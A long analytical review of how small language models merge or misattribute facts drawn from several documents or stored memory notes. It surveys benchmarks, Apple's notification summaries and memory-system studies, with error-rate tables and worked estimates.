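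Neutral filler barely lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right at least 96% of the time in 32,000-token prompts. When sentences about secret codes filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time if no other sentence mentioned the river, and 25% to 52% of the time if at least one did.

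The lower range is weak evidence of the models' ability, because those prompts had no single right answer. Nothing marked 4821 as the true code and, say, 7310 as false, so a careful human reader could only have guessed. The same problem arises in notes when two bullets disagree about Ines Duarte's office, and a model that picks the wrong bullet makes a single-source error.

The 97% to 100% result is more informative. It comes mostly from 512-token prompts, which held about 40 sentences about other nouns, judging by how often the nouns repeated. A model that gave the river the mountain's code, for example, would be merging facts, and the models did this in at most 3% of cases. That is no higher than the slip rate assumed earlier for a completion with ten details, even though these models are at the small end of the range.

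It is also far better than the 44.7% that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored in the word-pair test by Ravulapalli and colleagues, perhaps because Liu used complete sentences and a question that repeated the correct sentence word for word. A user who asks "Who deals with suppliers?" doesn't repeat a bullet word for word. Still, this is good evidence that a small model can keep dozens of similar facts apart when each is a full sentence that names its subject.

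### One false passage among five

Setiawan's main experiment tested whether small models notice that a passage is false. A program took a passage that answered a question and replaced the answer with something of the same type. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it changed Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer's throughout the passage but left the text about Lynn's birth in New Orleans unchanged. It then shuffled the false passage in with four real ones that were related to the question but didn't contain the answer. The program could do this for 532 questions.

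The right response was to decline, since no reliable passage supported an answer. Setiawan tried five ways of encouraging the models to do so:

| Method | Answered despite the false passage | Answered when the passages were right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't mention declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Prompt says to decline if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Prompt also asks the model to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
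| Decline if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Having the model reason first helped only slightly, presumably because the text looked sufficient. Comparing the text with what the model had learned worked better but also rejected many good answers. That comparison wouldn't help with the staff notes, because the model learned nothing about Ines Duarte in training.

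Across the five methods, the three models declined about 71% of the time and gave 2,350 answers. Of these, 59.6% were the planted name, 36.2% were other wrong answers and 4.3% were correct answers that the models must have remembered or guessed.

Repeating the planted name is a single-source error. "Anne Archer" is false, but the model found the song and the singer together in one passage and accurately reported what it said. The program had paired them wrongly before the model read the passage. An assistant that repeats a note-writer's mistake makes the same kind of error, and better binding would not prevent it.

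Any merged facts would be among the other wrong answers, for instance if the model named a singer from one of the four unedited passages. That category also includes wrong answers from memory and garbled versions of the planted name, and Setiawan doesn't separate the three. When the prompt didn't mention declining, the category made up 29% to 31% of each model's responses on Natural Questions and 39% to 55% on HotpotQA. The experiment's design may partly explain the difference. The prompt had only one supporting passage, the edited one, so on HotpotQA the model often lacked one of the facts it had to join and may have used a detail from another passage instead.

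A separate condition suggests that the models seldom took names from unhelpful passages alone. When all five passages were related to the question but lacked the answer, the models answered no more than 1% of the time if the prompt told them to decline when the text was insufficient. Without that instruction, they still answered less than 4% of the time, except for Phi-4-mini, which answered 26.7% of the time on Natural Questions. The output format probably helped, because it made the model choose between "answer" and "abstain" before it wrote anything else. If some of the other wrong answers were merged facts, the false passage may have encouraged them by leading the model to treat the passages as sufficient.

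### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple's widely used notification summaries resemble the setup more closely than these tests do. In December 2024, the BBC reported that Apple had launched the feature in the UK, where it groups a phone's notifications and summarises them with AI. Apple (2024) describes the phone's language model as having about 3 billion parameters, compressed to an average of 3.7 bits each, with a small add-on trained to summarise notifications. So a small model reads several short texts about different things and writes one completion. However, the texts are headlines instead of stored notes, nobody asks a question, and each story usually gets its own phrase between semicolons.

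The BBC covered two false lines in December, and two more in January 2025 in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*:

| False line | Story behind it | Other stories in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione's arrest after the murder of Brian Thompson | Syria; a police raid in South Korea |
| "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court's warrant for Netanyahu's arrest | Jussie Smollett's conviction; Matt Gaetz's withdrawal |
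| "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler's win in the semi-final | An arrest attempt in South Korea; flu cases |
| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Apparently a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player | The line-up for the darts final |

The lines about Netanyahu and Littler are single-source errors, in which a warrant became an arrest and a semi-final became the championship. The BBC could not verify the screenshot of the Netanyahu summary, which a journalist had posted online. The Mangione line is probably a single-source error too, because nobody in the summary's other two stories had shot himself, while Mangione's own story included the shooting of Thompson. The model may have confused two people from that same story.

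The Nadal line looks most like a merged fact. "Brazilian" and "gay" fit Reis da Silva, while Nadal is Spanish, so the model attached one player's details to another's name. Whether this counts as merging depends on where the name came from. If it came from a separate alert, the model mixed two alerts. If it came from the story about Reis da Silva, the line is a single-source error. If it appeared in neither, the model supplied it from training, and it is an invented detail. HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds* puts Nadal in the same story but cites no source. The BBC shows the original alerts behind the Littler summary but not those behind the Nadal one. The published details therefore don't establish that any of the four lines mixed alerts.

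Apple suspended its news summaries in January 2025, the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. A test version of iOS 26 restored them that summer with a warning, quoted by AppleInsider, that they "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still describes a feature that summarises "long or stacked notifications". Apple's newest models include an updated 3-billion-parameter model for phones and a 20-billion-parameter model that uses 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. It is unclear which of them produces the summaries.

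There is no public figure for how often the feature confuses one alert with another. In 2024, Apple had people grade 750 summaries for each type of use, including summaries of several documents at once, but published only the overall shares rated good or poor. Graders would presumably have marked a summary as poor if it attached one alert's detail to another's subject, but also if it left something out.

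## The same facts from one document and from several

If models merge facts because the facts arrive in separate texts, they should make fewer mistakes when a single text contains them all. AmbigDocs suggested they do, since its models did much better with one passage than with several. Three other experiments test the idea in different ways, though none counted merged facts. In the first, small models learned the same stories either whole or in pieces. In the second, large models summarised between two and ten documents. The third kept the prompt the same and varied how many of its documents a question drew on.

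### Stories learned whole or in pieces

For *EpiK-Eval*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2023) generated 1,800 very short stories from 18 templates. In one story, Tom goes fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing again on Saturday. The researchers trained one copy of each model on whole stories and another on the same sentences split into 6,800 separate texts, with titles such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 2/3". No two stories shared a name, so the titles showed which pieces belonged together.

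The models were T5 and Flan-T5, with under 100 million to about 3 billion parameters, and OPT, with 125 million to 2.7 billion. All of these models are small and now old.

To answer a question such as how many times Tom went fishing, a model had to write out his whole story from memory, add any reasoning the task needed, and then give the answer. Both copies learned this format from 1,800 sample answers about other stories. The hallucination rate was the share of recalled sentences that didn't match the real story.

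On the training texts, this rate was never above 0.2% for either kind of copy, so the copies trained on pieces had learned their sentences almost perfectly. On new questions, the copies trained on pieces recalled false sentences much more often than those trained on whole stories. The paper shows these rates in a chart but doesn't give exact numbers. Larger models had lower rates in both conditions.

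The copies trained on pieces made their extra mistakes in recall. When one of them recalled a story correctly, it generally reasoned about it as well as the other copy did. This is evidence against weak reasoning as the main cause, although the comparison covers only the stories that those copies recalled, which may have been the easier ones.

Prato and colleagues estimate that a model trained on pieces would need 172 billion parameters to match an 80-million-parameter model trained on whole stories. This assumes that recall keeps improving with size at the same pace, up to a model almost 60 times larger than any they tested. The figure is best read as evidence that increasing model size was a very inefficient way to make up for training on pieces.

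Some of the published mistakes look like merging. Mayr was in New York on Monday and Vancouver on Tuesday, but a model swapped the two cities. Demontre went hunting with Taifa on Tuesday and canoeing with Maibelle on Thursday, but a model moved the canoeing trip to Tuesday. Both mistakes combine details from two true sentences, though in each case the two sentences are about the same person.

It is harder to tell whether the models took details from other people's stories. One model correctly recalled that Hailey worked from home on Wednesday, then added Friday. The researchers used the template for that story for 100 stories, and it allowed only three days, so Friday was true of many other people. The model could have taken it from one of them or picked a day at random. Most templates drew on similarly short lists, so a wrong detail was usually true of someone else. We therefore can't tell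 from this experiment whether the models were merging stories or guessing.

### What carries over to notes in a prompt

In EpiK-Eval, the facts are in the model's weights, while an assistant's notes are in the prompt. Prato and colleagues attribute their result to training, which rewards a model for predicting the next word within a text. If part 1 of Tom's story doesn't help to predict part 3, training does little to teach the model that they belong together. A model that reads both parts in one prompt doesn't need to have learned this, because attention lets it use every earlier note as it writes. The error rates and the 172-billion estimate therefore don't apply to bullets in a prompt.

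They would be more relevant to a developer who trained a small model on users' notes instead of supplying the notes with each question. That developer would do better to train on each person's complete record than on separate bullets.

The models could reproduce each sentence separately and still assemble a false story. So testing whether a model can repeat single notes from a prompt doesn't establish that it can combine them correctly.

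### Adding documents to a summary

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to the setup in question, because each model read several texts in one prompt and wrote one completion. But the texts were full documents, the completion was a list of bullets, and the models were large. Llama 3.1 had 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2 had 72 billion. The developers of the other three, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, haven't published the models' sizes.

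The documents were artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each, with a list of the points in each one. A prompt included 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents and asked for a bulleted summary of every point about a particular subtopic. GPT-4o-mini compared the bullets with the listed points. The error rate was the share of a summary's bullets that matched no listed point, averaged across summaries.

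These error rates averaged between 20% and 45% for news and between 52% and 75% for conversations, and they barely depended on the number of documents. Going from two news articles to ten lengthened the average prompt from about 1,800 tokens to 8,600, but the error rate changed by no more than about five percentage points for four of the models. Gemini's rose by up to ten. Adding documents mainly made the models leave out more of the relevant points.

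This is a problem for the simple theory that more documents mean more errors. By the count used for the staff example, ten documents about one subject each would allow 45 times as many false pairings as two. If the number of possible false pairings determined the error rate, the rate should have climbed steeply.

The kinds of error also fit the theory badly. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets from summaries of two documents and labelled the mistakes by hand. For news articles, the table gives the share of each model's errors that received each label. A bullet could receive more than one label.

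| Model | Generic or needless | Off-topic or repeated | Misrepresented | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

Most of these "hallucinations" were bullets that the summary didn't need, such as restatements of the subtopic or closing remarks. Only about seven of the 218 errors were fabrications, bullets that contradicted the documents or had no support in them. A merged fact would probably count as a fabrication, or as a misrepresentation if the change was subtle. Together, those two labels apply to at most about a fifth of the errors for four models and two-fifths for Qwen 2.

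Merging could have increased even though the error rate stayed steady. The researchers labelled the types of error only for pairs of documents, so nobody knows whether merged facts became more common with ten. Padding may have become less common, since the models tended to write too many bullets when they had few documents. A pair of conversations contained only two relevant points on average. If a model wrote five bullets and each point matched one of them, three would count as errors. Ten conversations contained about six relevant points, which gave each bullet a better chance of matching one. That should have lowered the error rate, but an increase in merging could have offset the drop.

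When the prompt asked about a subtopic that none of the documents covered, GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models generally did this more often as the number of documents grew, although Llama 3.1 was only slightly affected. The small models tested on HotpotQA showed a similar pattern when the search improved.

The models also had trouble tracking which document a point came from. In another version of the task, they had to list only points that appeared in at least two documents. Error rates were on average 10.5 percentage points higher for news and 4.2 higher for conversations. Of the errors that the researchers labelled by hand, 59% to 67% were points that appeared in only one document. Such a point may be true, but the model has lost track of its source, even at 70 billion parameters.

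### How the scoring treated merged bullets

The scoring matched bullets and listed points one to one, so a bullet that accurately combined two points could count as an error. Belem and colleagues checked by hand and found that this explained most of the bullets wrongly scored as hallucinations. The published error rates therefore include some correct combinations, like the statement that Olsen and Duarte both joined before 2020.

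False combinations could probably pass the grading. GPT-4o-mini rated each match as full, partial or absent, and the main results count a partial match as correct, so a bullet with one right detail and one borrowed detail might get credit. The listed points for the conversations also leave out people's names. For example, one point is that a patient rates their symptoms as 7 out of 10. If a prompt contained two patients and the model gave the 7 to the wrong one, the bullet could still match that point.

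The conversations involve several people in similar situations, so they are the closest match in this study to the staff list. Their scoring is also the least reliable. Counting partial matches as errors would change their results by up to 30 points, compared with less than five for news.

### Questions that draw on one document or several

RIKER, a test of how well models answer questions about business documents, directly compares answers drawn from one document with answers drawn from several, and it includes small models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced the test with 33 models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) repeated it with 35 models, from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, and processed 172 billion tokens.

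The software first fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, sales agents and rents. It then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff reviews, in which the same names recur. Because the documents come from the database, the software already has the right answer to every question and can score the models without a human or another model as judge.

Some questions need one document, such as "What is the monthly rent?" for a particular lease. Others, which Roig calls aggregation questions, need several. A model may have to count a landlord's leases, add up the rents, compare two landlords, list someone's tenants or find the latest date on which a lease ends. The table shows results from the larger study with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The last column is a calculation explained below.

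| Model | One document | Several documents | Predicted from three look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8% | 18.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, later version | 88.2% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.8% | 42.3% | 54.6% |
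| Qwen3 14B | 82.8% | 43.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.9% | 80.6% | 75.0% |

Small models usually lost much more accuracy than large ones when a question needed several documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33 points lower on those questions, while the 405B version scored only nine points lower. The 1B model had little accuracy to lose. But the later version of Qwen3 4B scored over 30 points higher on these questions than the original Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B models. Evidently, a 4-billion-parameter model is big enough to answer most of them, and the older models lacked something that better training could supply.

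Ordinary look-up errors could account for most of the Llama gap, so it doesn't have to mean that the models have special trouble combining documents. Suppose an aggregation question needs three correct look-ups, and each succeeds as often as a one-document question does. Llama 3.1 8B would then score 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67, or 30%, close to its actual 34%. The same calculation comes within five points of the actual score for the Llama models from 3 to 405 billion parameters. However, three is a guess chosen to fit the scores, since Roig doesn't report how many documents a typical question needs. A model could also sometimes guess the right answer, for example when asked which of two landlords has more leases.

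They can't account for all of the gap in the original Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which scored 9 to 13 points below the prediction. Mixing up details might be part of the reason, but so might poor counting or arithmetic.

For merged facts, the more serious limitation is that the model read the whole collection even when a question was about only one document. In the first study, the shortest prompt contained 110 documents. A model that gave the rent from the wrong lease would be merging facts, but its answer would count as a one-document error. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure merging, because the errors on either kind of question could include merged facts.

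The first paper also overstates its result in claiming that every model did worse on aggregation questions. At 32,000 tokens, nine of the 33 models did better on them, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 60.2% on aggregation and 57.7% on one-document questions. That test had only 110 questions in total, so small differences mean little. In the larger study, which used more questions, only two of the 35 models did better on aggregation, both by about a point or less.

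Longer prompts reduced accuracy more on aggregation questions than on one-document questions. In the first study, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 92.6% on aggregation questions with 110 documents, 80.8% with 369 and 59.6% with 637, while its one-document scores were 91.4%, 94.0% and 88.8%. Llama 3.1 8B, tested only on the two smaller collections, fell from 31.3% to 16.0% on aggregation questions and from 64.5% to 51.1% on one-document questions.

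This result seems to contradict the summarisation study because the tasks are different. The number of leases rose from 10 to 60, so a model that had to count them or add up their rents also had more to find. Leaving out one lease makes a total wrong, but leaving a point out of a summary doesn't make any of its bullets false. A small model that has to report totals across many notes would probably do better if ordinary software did the sums.

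### Whether a wrong total is a hallucination

Roig doesn't count wrong answers to aggregation questions as hallucinations because they mix several kinds of failure. The model may have missed a document, made an arithmetic mistake or lost track of what it had read. The first paper calls the results "synthesis failures, not hallucination in any useful sense". To measure invention separately, Roig asks about people who appear in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document lacks.

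Suppose a landlord has two leases, at $1,000 and $1,200 a month, for a total of $2,200. A model that gives the total as $1,000 may have missed a lease, and one that gives $2,300 may have added wrongly. Neither has invented a tenant or a rent. A developer would fix the first error with better search and the second with a calculator, but a single hallucination rate would not distinguish them.

However, all three totals would look equally reliable to the person who asked. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with a chosen reference source. In its example, a summary claims that a company's revenue exceeded analysts' expectations when the article reports that it missed them. By that definition, a total that conflicts with the leases is also a hallucination, whatever caused it.

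Roig's own definitions also make the exclusion hard to defend. The broadest measure, faithfulness, is meant to cover all questions that the model had enough information to answer. That includes aggregation questions, because the leases are in the prompt. The second paper's introduction describes misattributing facts across documents as a danger, but none of its measures isolates that mistake.

Wrong totals are therefore faithfulness errors in the ordinary sense, but they shouldn't all be treated as merged facts. If a model answered $3,700 because it had included another landlord's $1,500 lease, that would be a merged fact, but nobody could be sure of the cause from the total alone.

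Answers to the questions designed to catch invention may also contain merged facts. Although Roig argues that any answer about a landlord who doesn't exist must be fabricated, because the documents contain no such information, a model could answer with a real landlord's rent. That would be similar to the error in the TASK Memory test, where models applied a note's answer to the wrong subject. Llama 3.1 8B answered 40% of the invention questions and Qwen3 8B answered 27%. Llama's 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions answered 53% and 27%, so size did not reliably predict the rate. Neither paper reports how many of the answers matched a detail in some other document.

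The list questions could be more informative than the totals. If a model has to name all of a landlord's tenants, each error can be checked against the database. Another landlord's tenant would be a merged fact, a name found in no document an invented detail, and a missing name an omission. Roig plans to publish the raw answers and the database, and nine of the 35 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Sorting those models' answers this way would give a rate of merged facts for small models, though from full documents instead of bullets.

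## Assistants that store memories and answer from them

An assistant that keeps notes can merge facts when a model writes or updates a note, or when a model reads several notes to write an answer. Mistakes in the notes last, because even a model that reads a note perfectly will repeat a merged fact in it every time the search retrieves that note.

### How a shortened note leads to a merge

Some merges begin at the writing step but appear only in the answer. Suppose Ines Duarte's assistant reads these sentences in two different documents:

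- Eva Lund, director of Halden Packaging, resigned on 4 March.
- Peter Strand is the director of Norvik Freight.

When Lund, a director at one of Duarte's suppliers, resigns, a model that writes short notes might store "The director resigned" and "Peter Strand is the director". Both notes are true, but when Duarte asks what has changed at her suppliers, the obvious way to combine them is the false statement "Peter Strand has resigned as director". The answering model can't detect the mistake because nothing in the notes distinguishes the two directors, so it can at most ask Duarte which one resigned. Including Lund's name, her company and the date in the first note would have added seven words.

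Assistants can drop qualifying details when they write notes to memory. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Mem0 turned "a user mentioned Alice was promoted" into "Alice's clearance is admin". The note omitted that the promotion was hearsay and added a clearance that nobody had mentioned, and an access-control agent then acted on it. In an example from *MemFail*, Captain Aurelio recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The stored notes included the proverb and a cup but omitted the tea.

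Missing details don't always produce false statements. Asked whether Aurelio would recite his proverb after an offer of biscuits, the model answered "Maybe". In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, when an assistant designed for personal devices had forgotten something, it asked the user instead of inventing an answer 99% of the time. But that assistant kept a compressed copy of its working state instead of notes. A model may also detect a missing memory more easily than it detects that "the director" could mean two people.

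### Errors in the notes themselves

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answer, so they can't show whether the notes the system stored were wrong. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scored each step separately. The researchers generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, and a list of 14,948 facts to remember, some of which replaced earlier ones. Six memory systems, including Mem0, took notes on the conversations, and GPT-4o compared these notes with the list. GPT-4o also answered 3,467 questions, using the 20 notes that seemed most relevant to each.

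| Step | Error | Range across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Writing new notes | Inaccurate notes | 38% to 68% |
| Writing new notes | Facts missed | 26% to 85% |
| Updating old notes | Wrong updates | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Updating old notes | Updates missed | 37% to 94% |
| Answering questions | Wrong or invented answers | 15% to 30% |
| Answering questions | No answer because a memory was missing | 18% to 35% |

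The systems skipped most of the updates, which is the only reason the update step looks safe. Between 0.7% and 9.6% of the updates they made were wrong.

The high error rates for new notes are partly due to traps in the test, though these probably explain only a small part of Mem0's errors. In 2,648 places, the assistant mentions something false and the user neither confirms nor corrects it. In one published example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, the user replies about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. Mem0 stored the false detail in about 43% of these cases, or roughly 1,100. The inaccuracies in all 16,291 of its notes were equivalent to about 6,400 wrong notes.

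HaluMem has no category for merging. It also gives the systems few chances to mistake one person for another, because fewer than 9% of the facts concern the user's relationships with others. Since Chen and colleagues tested complete products, the results don't show how well small models write notes.

Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, did test small models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage notes and compared it with other models trained for the same job, which had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model read a long text one chunk at a time, and could add, revise or delete notes after each chunk. GPT-4o-mini then checked every update for three kinds of serious error:

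- omission, when the notes lack key information from the chunk
- corruption, when an update "changes, contradicts, misattributes, or mixes" a supported fact
- hallucination, when an update adds a fact that neither the chunk nor the earlier notes support.

Merged facts would count as corruption, and one of the published examples is clearly a merge. A passage about Paris listed Molière and Racine among 17th-century writers, and Voltaire and Rousseau among 18th-century ones. MEM1, a 7-billion-parameter model, stored a note that put Voltaire in the 17th century with Molière. The two lists were in neighbouring sentences of the same chunk, so a small model can merge facts before a search brings any notes together. But corruption also covers single-source errors, such as a note in which MEM1 misrepresented a description of lost church mosaics.

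The next table gives the share of updates with each type of error. The last column is calculated using the improvement over the best competitor that Yang and colleagues report for their model on each type.

| Error | Their 4B model | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | 13.5% |
| Corruption | 0.14% | 0.67% |
| Hallucination | 0.01% | 0.02% |

These rates are low, but they apply to every update, so errors accumulate. If each update has an independent 0.67% chance of corrupting a fact, the notes on a text of 100 chunks have a 49% chance of containing at least one corrupted fact. At 0.14%, the chance is 13%. *TrackMem* (2026), a memory system for financial conversations, has the same weakness. If its note-writer picks the wrong entity or merges two quantities into one entry, the error stays until a later session revises it.

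The lowest corruption rate among the competitors, 0.67%, may also be misleadingly low. A model that stores less has fewer chances to corrupt details, and one competitor, the 8-billion-parameter AtomMem, stored nothing from a passage about clothing as a mark of status. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed some subtle mixtures, and it was instructed to overlook errors that were unlikely to matter later.

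Some notes combined two subjects. For example, Mem-T, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote a note about a genus of cactus that also named a president of the Rock Island Railroad. Yang and colleagues classify this as a hallucination because nothing in the chunk or the earlier notes supported it. Such a note could also cause problems later, because a search for either subject will retrieve both.

Small models may be better at matching a fact to the right person than to the right type of detail. Deng and Sinchaisri had four models file facts from messages under a person and a type of detail. None chose the wrong person, but for three of them the most common confusion was filing a room under "meeting". The messages were short and written for the test, though, so choosing the right person was probably easier than it would be in a long document.

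### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

When an answer is wrong, a developer needs to know whether to fix the notes, the search or the answering model. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to identify which of these was at fault in a sample of 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave to questions about long conversations. People agreed with 93% of GPT-5.2's detailed labels.

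For questions that the conversation did answer, the method looks for the first point at which the answer went missing:

1. If the answer was not in the stored notes, the fault lies in writing.
2. If it was in the stored notes but the search didn't return it, the fault lies in retrieval.
3. If the search did return it, the fault lies in retrieval when the other notes misled the model, and in composition when the model simply reasoned badly.

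Retrieval caused 63.8% of these errors. But when the conversation did not answer the question and the model should have declined, writing caused 97.7% of the errors, usually because an unsupported or overgeneralised note made the question look answerable.

The third rule affects how merged facts are classified. Suppose the search returns Duarte's bullet and Reid's, and the model puts Duarte in Reid's office. Ha and colleagues would probably count this as a retrieval error, reasoning that a better search would have left out Reid's bullet. That is reasonable for a developer who can improve the search, but the 63.8% therefore includes an unknown number of errors that the model made while reading. Retrieval and reading errors are hard to separate anyway, because a bullet that distracts one model may not distract another.

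Ha and colleagues focus mainly on confusion between types of memory: lasting facts, single events and rules for how to behave. In their example, a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The note-writer stores that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and omits a warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The note leaves out who it was about, as "The director resigned" does, and could lead the assistant to recommend the drug to someone it might harm.

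Confusion between types of memory contributed to 55.6% of the errors on answerable questions and 66.6% of those on unanswerable ones, but these figures don't measure how often facts were merged. Duarte's job and her last business trip are different types of memory about one person. Duarte's job and Reid's are the same type of memory about two people, so a system that separates memories by type would still keep the whole staff list together.

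### Wrong answers from the right notes

*MemFail* also assigns each error to a step, and it counts a reading error only when the search returned the right memory and the model still answered wrongly. The model that read the memories, gpt-5-mini, rarely failed at this step, but it is not a small model by the definition used here. People checked 364 memories by hand and found that 214 had been lost or damaged before reaching the model. It used the other 150 correctly, though with a sample of 150 the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

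In the published reading errors, the model ignores a condition or is needlessly cautious. At most, it misreads a single source, rather than merging details from several. In one example, Marek gives a carved coin to people who have been his friends for at least seven years, and someone who has known him for eight years asks whether they will get one. The model was given the rule but answered, "Probably — but not guaranteed." In another, a terrier called Nacho barks at passers-by only from the upstairs balcony. Nacho is downstairs, but the model predicted that he would probably run upstairs and start barking.

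A third case is much closer to a merged fact. Some questions were about a person who appears in none of the notes, such as "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?" when the notes describe Yuki Tanaka's allergy. The assistant should say that it has no information about Brooks. But when the search returned up to 20 notes instead of five, the model sometimes said that it didn't remember the person and then answered from somebody else's habits. The paper gives no separate rate for this mistake, and most answers to these questions were correct. Zhao and colleagues found the same mistake when they gave models a note about one subject and asked about another.

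Their test is still the closest one to small models reading stored notes. It also found the opposite problem. In five of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the model used notes that contradicted its training 15 to 29 percentage points less often than other notes. Telling a model to rely more on its notes might therefore reduce this error but encourage the other.

Models can easily attach a date to the wrong event. *MemTrace* (2026) describes models that had to turn a phrase such as "last Saturday" into a date. The notes included the time of each message, but a model might answer with the date of the message or work from a different memory on a similar topic. If a user went to one concert in June and another in August, the model could give the June concert an August date, which would be a merged fact even though both memories concern the same user. Writing the full date in the note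 would remove the need for this calculation.

Larger models also make errors when the right text is in the prompt. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya ran Qwen3-32B on 500 questions about long chat histories, and it answered 24.9% correctly. Three people sorted the results. When the search had failed, the model often responded that it didn't know. But it also made up answers to some questions when the text it had been given contained the correct answer, and better search would not fix those errors.

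Tasks seem to be much harder when they require two memories at once. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tested simulated robots that first acquired memories of a user and then had to act on them. Compared with the first stage, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points on tasks that needed one memory and by 30.5 points on tasks that needed two. Llama-3.1-70B's fell by 23.3 and 83.4 points, to just 8.3% on the two-memory tasks. If it had used each memory as reliably as it did in the one-memory tasks, it would have succeeded about half the time. But the two-memory tasks also took many more steps, and a robot can fail without mixing up its memories.

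### From a list of facts to a paragraph

The closest measurement to the setup in question comes from a paper about something else. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) investigates which texts are best for training a model to be accurate. To make some of those texts, the researchers used the following process:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model (Mistral or Llama-2) wrote a short biography from memory.
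2. Mistral-7B split the biography into single claims.
3. A checking program removed the claims that the person's Wikipedia article didn't support.
4. Llama-3-8B received the remaining claims as a bulleted list and rewrote them as a natural paragraph, with instructions not to add or remove any information.

In the last step, a small model rewrites the bullets as one paragraph. If every step had worked perfectly, all the claims in the new paragraphs would have been true. When the researchers split these paragraphs into claims again and checked them, 94.4% of the claims were supported in paragraphs based on Mistral's biographies and 92.7% in those based on Llama-2's. They then examined 20 random samples that contained errors and found that the rewriting had caused five of them.

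If the rewriting caused a quarter of all the errors, it added an error to about 1.4% of claims in the first set (a quarter of 5.6%) and 1.8% in the second (a quarter of 7.3%). At those rates, a paragraph with ten claims would have a 13% to 17% chance of containing at least one new error, compared with 26% at the 3% slip rate assumed for the staff list.

The estimate is very rough. With only 20 samples, the true share of errors due to rewriting could be from 11% to 47%, which would put the rate between about 0.6% and 3.4% of claims. The calculation also assumes that each sample contained one error, and the paper doesn't state whether a sample was a claim or a whole paragraph. In a separate test, the checking program matched human judgement on only 83% of claims, so some of the other 15 errors may have been false alarms, and the program may have missed some real errors.

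It is also unclear how many of the five errors were merged facts, because the paper describes them only as hallucinations introduced during "merging", its term for turning a list into prose. Llama-3-8B could have combined two claims wrongly, for example by giving one job the dates of another, or added a detail that wasn't in the list.

Every list was about one person, so the model had little chance to give one person's details to another. It also had to use every claim rather than choose the relevant ones. Notes about several people would probably lead to more merged facts, but the experiment didn't measure how many more. The figures suggest that a small model can turn bullets into prose without changing most of them. The choice of model also matters. The researchers picked Llama-3-8B because Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B tended to leave claims out.

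### Fixes for notes and prompts

The obvious fix is to put the full name, the date and the source in every note, but none of the memory studies isolates the effect of adding names. The support for it comes from related evidence, such as Deng and Sinchaisri's work on people who share a name. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* shows one way to add names. Sentences from film and book plots often make little sense alone, so the researchers first had Mistral-7B rewrite each one with its pronouns replaced. They didn't compare the results with and without this step.

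One experiment tested the effect of recording which conversation each fact came from. It used a single store of 13,435 facts from ten conversations and 186 questions about speakers who shared a name with someone else. Without any filter, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. When the search took account of whom the user was talking to, the figure fell to 30.1%, and the system found just as many of the facts it needed. This is an easy improvement, but almost a third of the prompts still contained material that the model could merge. The figures also don't measure how often the model would have used that material.

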